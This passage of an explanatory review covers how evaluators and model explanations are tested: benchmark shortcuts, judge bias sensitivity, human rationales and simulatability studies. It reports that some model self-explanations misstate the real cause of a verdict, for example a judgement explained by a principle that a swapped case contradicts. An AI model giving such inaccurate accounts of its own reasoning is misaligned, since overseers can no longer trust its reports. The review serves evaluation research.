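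This last step matters because two models trained on the same data can use different patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second, which was associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 5.4. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by an average of 6.8 percentage points but had no clear effect on RoBERTa's.

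The contrast was even clearer in film reviews, where words such as "stupid" and "terrible" were strongly associated with negative reviews (odds ratio 6.7). But when GPT-4o removed such words and kept the opinion, BERT's output barely changed. None of the eight patterns tested on one set of reviews had a significant effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. These are some of the patterns they found:

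| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Worse answers | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Better answers | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | Better answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Better answers | 2.8 |

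In the Focus part, 82% of the answers with more than 300 words were the worse ones, so their odds of being worse were 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.6. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.4 gives odds of 0.71 for shorter answers, so about 42% of those were worse. A reward model that preferred short answers could do better than chance on this part without understanding the question.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran no reward model on these data, so the patterns are only possible reasons for a preference. Some may not be shortcuts. Refusing a harmful request is often the right answer, so a reward model that favours apologetic refusals in the Safety part may be judging correctly. In the part that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. That part may contain no shortcuts, or only ones too subtle to write as a line of code.

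### Testing whether evaluators are accurate

Benchmarks that test evaluators directly don't need a description of how the evaluators judge. According to *BiasScope* (2026), JudgeBench tests accuracy with 620 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o generated 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 270. ContextualJudgeBench, from 2025, uses pairs of answers to questions about a supplied text. The better answer may be the one that sticks to the text, or the one that declines to answer because the text lacks the necessary information.

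*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of small judges on JudgeBench. The general-purpose model Qwen3-8B scored 45%, while Selene, a model of similar size trained specifically to judge, scored 25%. Reward models the researchers trained themselves scored 57% to 61%.

The scores for LLM judges and reward models are not directly comparable. LLM judges saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so random guessing would give it 50%.

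Accuracy shows whether a judge reached the right verdict, but not how. A judge that checks the arithmetic will reach the same verdict as one that prefers the more confident answer whenever the correct answer is also the more confident one.

### Testing whether irrelevant features sway them

Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench is much more informative about a judge's reasons because it changes a chosen feature and tests the judge again. It covers 12 biases, including favouring answers that are longer, cite authorities, look attractive, sound assertive, flatter the user or appear first. For each bias, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers from a collection where people had marked the better one.

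For biases of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. For example, the true statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 might be paired with a false one that begins "Undoubtedly". For other biases, the researchers swap the answers, add a personal detail to the better one, or insert a sentence, such as one claiming that most people prefer the worse answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rechecks the rewritten pairs, and the researchers keep those where its choice still matches the original human preference. This removes pairs where the edit changed which answer was better, but it may also remove pairs where the added feature biased Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice.

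The main score is the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity = correct judgements that become wrong / all judgements that were correct at first

It starts from judgements that were correct before the feature was added, so that later errors can be attributed to bias from that feature and not to a judge that could not answer correctly in the first place.

Here are the results for six of the 18 judges. The last column is calculated from the published counts of changed judgements:

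| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | Bias sensitivity (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 384 | 291 | 81.8 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 476 | 273 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 | 47.6 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1 | 42.4 | 1,251 | 352 | 46.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 83.0 | 11.4 | 288 | 243 | 81.5 |
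| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 23.3 | 588 | 161 | 68.9 |

The last two are reward models with almost the same accuracy before the edits, but one was twice as sensitive to the added features, a difference that an accuracy test would not have shown. Reward models were tested on only nine of the biases, because the other three depend on showing both answers together, so their overall rates aren't exactly comparable with those of the other judges. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

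The counts also show that bias sensitivity overstates the bias of the best judges. After the edits, the Skywork model got 288 judgements wrong that it had previously got right, but it also corrected 243 mistakes. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056). Many of the changed judgements probably came from incidental effects of rewriting rather than a consistent preference for the added feature.

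A judge's results on separate biases are more informative about its reasons than its overall rate is. Adding specific but misleading details reversed 69% of Prometheus's correct judgements and less than 2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Results like these could serve as known answers for testing a global explanation. A faithful description should mention a weakness for specific details in Prometheus but not in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

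Some of the features are hard to interpret, though. To test for racial bias, the researchers put a statement such as "I am black" at the start of the better answer. This reversed 55% of one reward model's correct judgements. But a personal remark is out of place in an answer to an unrelated question, and the model might give a lower score to any answer that opens with one. A tester could check this by comparing the result with that of a neutral remark, such as "I am left-handed".

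A low sensitivity doesn't prove that a judge ignores a feature either. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which the worse answers had the biasing features. Its bias sensitivity was 9.3%, against 31.2% for a version with ordinary training. But its accuracy rose from 77.2% on the original pairs to 83.7% on the biased ones. The irrelevant features made the worse answers easier to reject, so the model had probably learned to count some of those features against an answer. The sensitivity score misses this because it counts only correct judgements that become wrong. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would look perfectly robust on the authority test, even if it rejected good answers for citing their sources.

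## Tests against human reasons and human predictions

People can provide the standard for testing an explanation in two ways. They can mark the reasons for a correct judgement, which a tester then compares with the explanation. Or they can read the explanation and try to predict what the model will do.

### Comparing explanations with people's reasons

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of text in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. In film reviews, for example, people had highlighted the phrases that make a review positive or negative. The researchers scored how well several ways of ranking words matched these marks, with 1 meaning that every marked word ranked above every unmarked one. They also measured comprehensiveness, the fall in output without the top-ranked words. These are the results for two of the collections:

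| Ranking method | Film reviews: match with people | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Common-sense questions: match with people | Common-sense questions: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | **0.417** | 0.129 | **0.606** | 0.080 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.280 | **0.187** | 0.544 | **0.223** |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

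Attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, matched people's marks best on both collections. But removing LIME's top words lowered the output more than removing the words with the highest attention weights. On the common-sense questions, LIME matched people less well than a random order did, yet removing its top words had three times the effect of removing random ones. A tester who had only the human marks would have rejected LIME, even though it best identified what the model was using. On two of the other collections, however, LIME came first on both measures.

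The original human marks often covered enough evidence to justify the answer but not all of it, so a method could lose points for highlighting good evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller marks for several datasets.

Human marks are more informative about models that decide in two stages, where one part picks out a snippet and another sees only that snippet, so the snippet must contain whatever the second part used. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model of this kind to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they also trained it on human marks, it scored 0.92 on the task, and its snippets had an overlap score of 0.69 with the human marks. Without that extra training, it scored 0.90 on the task, but the overlap score was 0.38. A model can therefore do nearly as well using words that people would not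 have chosen, and a faithful explanation of it would match their marks poorly.

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to automated evaluators. It was a competition for systems that score machine translations, and each system also had to score how much each word counted against the translation. For comparison, three or four people scored each translation and highlighted its errors, and the organisers counted a word as an error if most of them had highlighted it.

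One Romanian sentence meant that Serbian troops had begun pursuing the retreating Austrians. The machine translation was that they "started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted the date. One competing system gave its highest scores to "Austria" and "withdrawal", closely matching the annotators. Across the four language pairs, annotators' agreement on translation errors was moderate, from 0.45 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

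The organisers wanted to measure plausibility, but they also hoped to learn how evaluation systems reach their scores, which a good match with human-marked errors can't show. One track of the competition let teams train on data with the errors already marked, so a system could use one part to find errors and another to score translations by a different rule, such as penalising long sentences. Its explanations would look excellent but be unfaithful. The same could happen with an LLM judge that marks down an essay for its length and then points to a real mistake in it.

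Human marks can test faithfulness only if the tester has separate evidence that the model uses the same reasons. For the Romanian sentence, a tester could look for this evidence by changing "Austria" to "the Austrians" and checking whether the system's score rises. The tester can use the marks to choose which words to edit.

### What a prediction test needs

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. An explanation passes a simulatability test if it improves those predictions. Suppose an LLM judge fails an essay and gives the lack of a conclusion as its reason. Someone who has read this reason should be better at predicting the judge's verdict on a similar essay that has a conclusion.

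The test needs a comparison without explanations, because many judgements are easy to guess. The result is then the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A test of human predictions also needs new cases, since an explanation of a verdict usually reveals the verdict. If the new cases are almost identical to the original, people can do well by repeating the original answer. If they are too different, the explanation may not apply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites an example where a model says that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

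The new cases should include some where the supposed reason makes no difference. Karvonen and colleagues took moral disputes from Reddit, added the user's opinion, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 why another model had reached its verdict. Opus attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, including in the half of the cases where the opinion hadn't changed it. Opus therefore did no better than chance, though it would have scored perfectly on a test without those cases.

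Finally, the explanation must not give away the answer to the new case, a problem related to the weakness of RewardExplainer's prediction test.

### Studies with people

Gajcin and colleagues tested whether GloVE's rules help people predict a guard model's judgements. They recruited 18 people from their own organisation and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other group explanations from GELPE, the older method. Each person then predicted whether the guard model would label each of ten prompts harmful. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, not a significant difference.

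A study this small could have detected only a very large effect. If each group had nine people, it made 90 predictions, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 90 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 90) ≈ 0.073

The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for GELPE to a 16-point advantage for GloVE. With the one-sided test that Gajcin and colleagues used, the true difference would have to be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a two-point difference equally reliably would have required about 750 people in each group.

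The study also had no group without explanations, so its results don't show whether either method helped. The prompts came from XSTest. When the guard model was LlamaGuard, always answering "harmless" would have been correct about 61% of the time on average.

People rated GloVE's rules as more useful than GELPE's (*p* = 0.04). This is weak evidence even about their opinions, because Gajcin and colleagues tested several ratings, and one of them could easily produce a *p*-value that low by chance. They also report that participants struggled to understand the rules.

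A larger study did compare predictions with and without explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. A follow-up to "Do all birds fly?" might be "Do some birds fly?" People made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some of that small gain could come from seeing each question twice.

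Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how people can be distracted by a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. An explanation that makes people much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm, for example if it leads a teacher to stop checking an LLM judge's marks.

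### Language models in place of people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the predictor. Hong and Roth ran their test with language models as well as people. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by 15 to 16, compared with two points for people.

The comparison isn't exact, because the language models read explanations from three models and the people read only GPT-4's. But even on the questions that people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model's gain is therefore poor evidence of how much an explanation would help a person.

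Part of the gain may also come from the language models answering more often. They could decline to predict if they judged that they had too little information. On one type of follow-up, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined. An explanation could raise this score just by leading the model to guess instead of declining.

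A language model may also be unable to do the prediction task at all. Urban's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (2026), tested this on news summaries. An LLM judge, Selene Mini, read an article and five summaries and had to pick the one written by a small model, DistilBART. It had examples of DistilBART's work to learn from. In half the experiment, the examples also showed which sentences or phrases had most influenced each summary, according to an attribution method related to LIME.

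Without attributions, Selene Mini picked the right summary 6.4% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. It usually picked the summary by Llama 3, a larger model that writes more fluently. In one case it correctly described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, but matched this description to Llama 3's summary. Attributions made little difference. On a second set of articles, phrase-level attributions reduced accuracy from 6.2% to between 4.2% and 4.5%.

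The attributions may have been correct despite this failure. News articles put the main facts first, and in one of Urban's examples all the relevant summaries drew on the same two opening sentences. An attribution could correctly identify those sentences as the sources of DistilBART's summary without helping anyone tell that summary from the others. Urban suggests that a useful explanation for this task would describe the model's style.

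### Whether a model's own explanations help

The language model predictors in another study did much better, which makes it possible to ask what kind of explanation helps them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about a passage, then asked GPT-5 mini to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini always saw the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to its accuracy:

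| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | **24.0** | **18.4** | **22.3** |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The top attribution, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

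Quoting the most influential sentence was much more helpful than having a language model turn the attribution into smoother prose.

Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning was not specific to the model that produced it. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and still added 18.2 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. In one published example, the new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention such an office. GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning already contained the answer to the new question, so it would have helped to predict any model that read the passage carefully.

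Mayne and colleagues controlled for this directly. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case from the same data, which differed in at most two features. The researchers expressed the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

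normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The normalised gain was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, at 6%.

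Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families the gain was larger with the model's own explanations, but another model's explanations still provided about 90% of it. Mayne and colleagues see the rest as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But as with the choices of cereal, general opinions could shape both a model's judgements and its explanations.

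Some explanations were also seriously misleading, despite the average gain. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

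This design would suit an LLM judge. A tester could take pairs of similar essays and compare predictions made with the judge's own reasons, with another judge's reasons for the same mark, and with no reasons.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when predictors had to say which edits to real users' prompts would change a model's odd behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

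Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues studied classifications of structured data. A patient's record has only a few features, and an explanation that includes the important ones will often apply to the next patient. Karvonen and colleagues used long, messy prompts, and an explanation might not include the part that a particular edit changed. They also chose unexpected behaviour to study, so a sensible-sounding guess about its cause was more likely to be wrong.

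They then trained both Qwen models to explain their behaviour, using the results of experiments on edited prompts. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and the strong predictors had already predicted well from the conversation alone.
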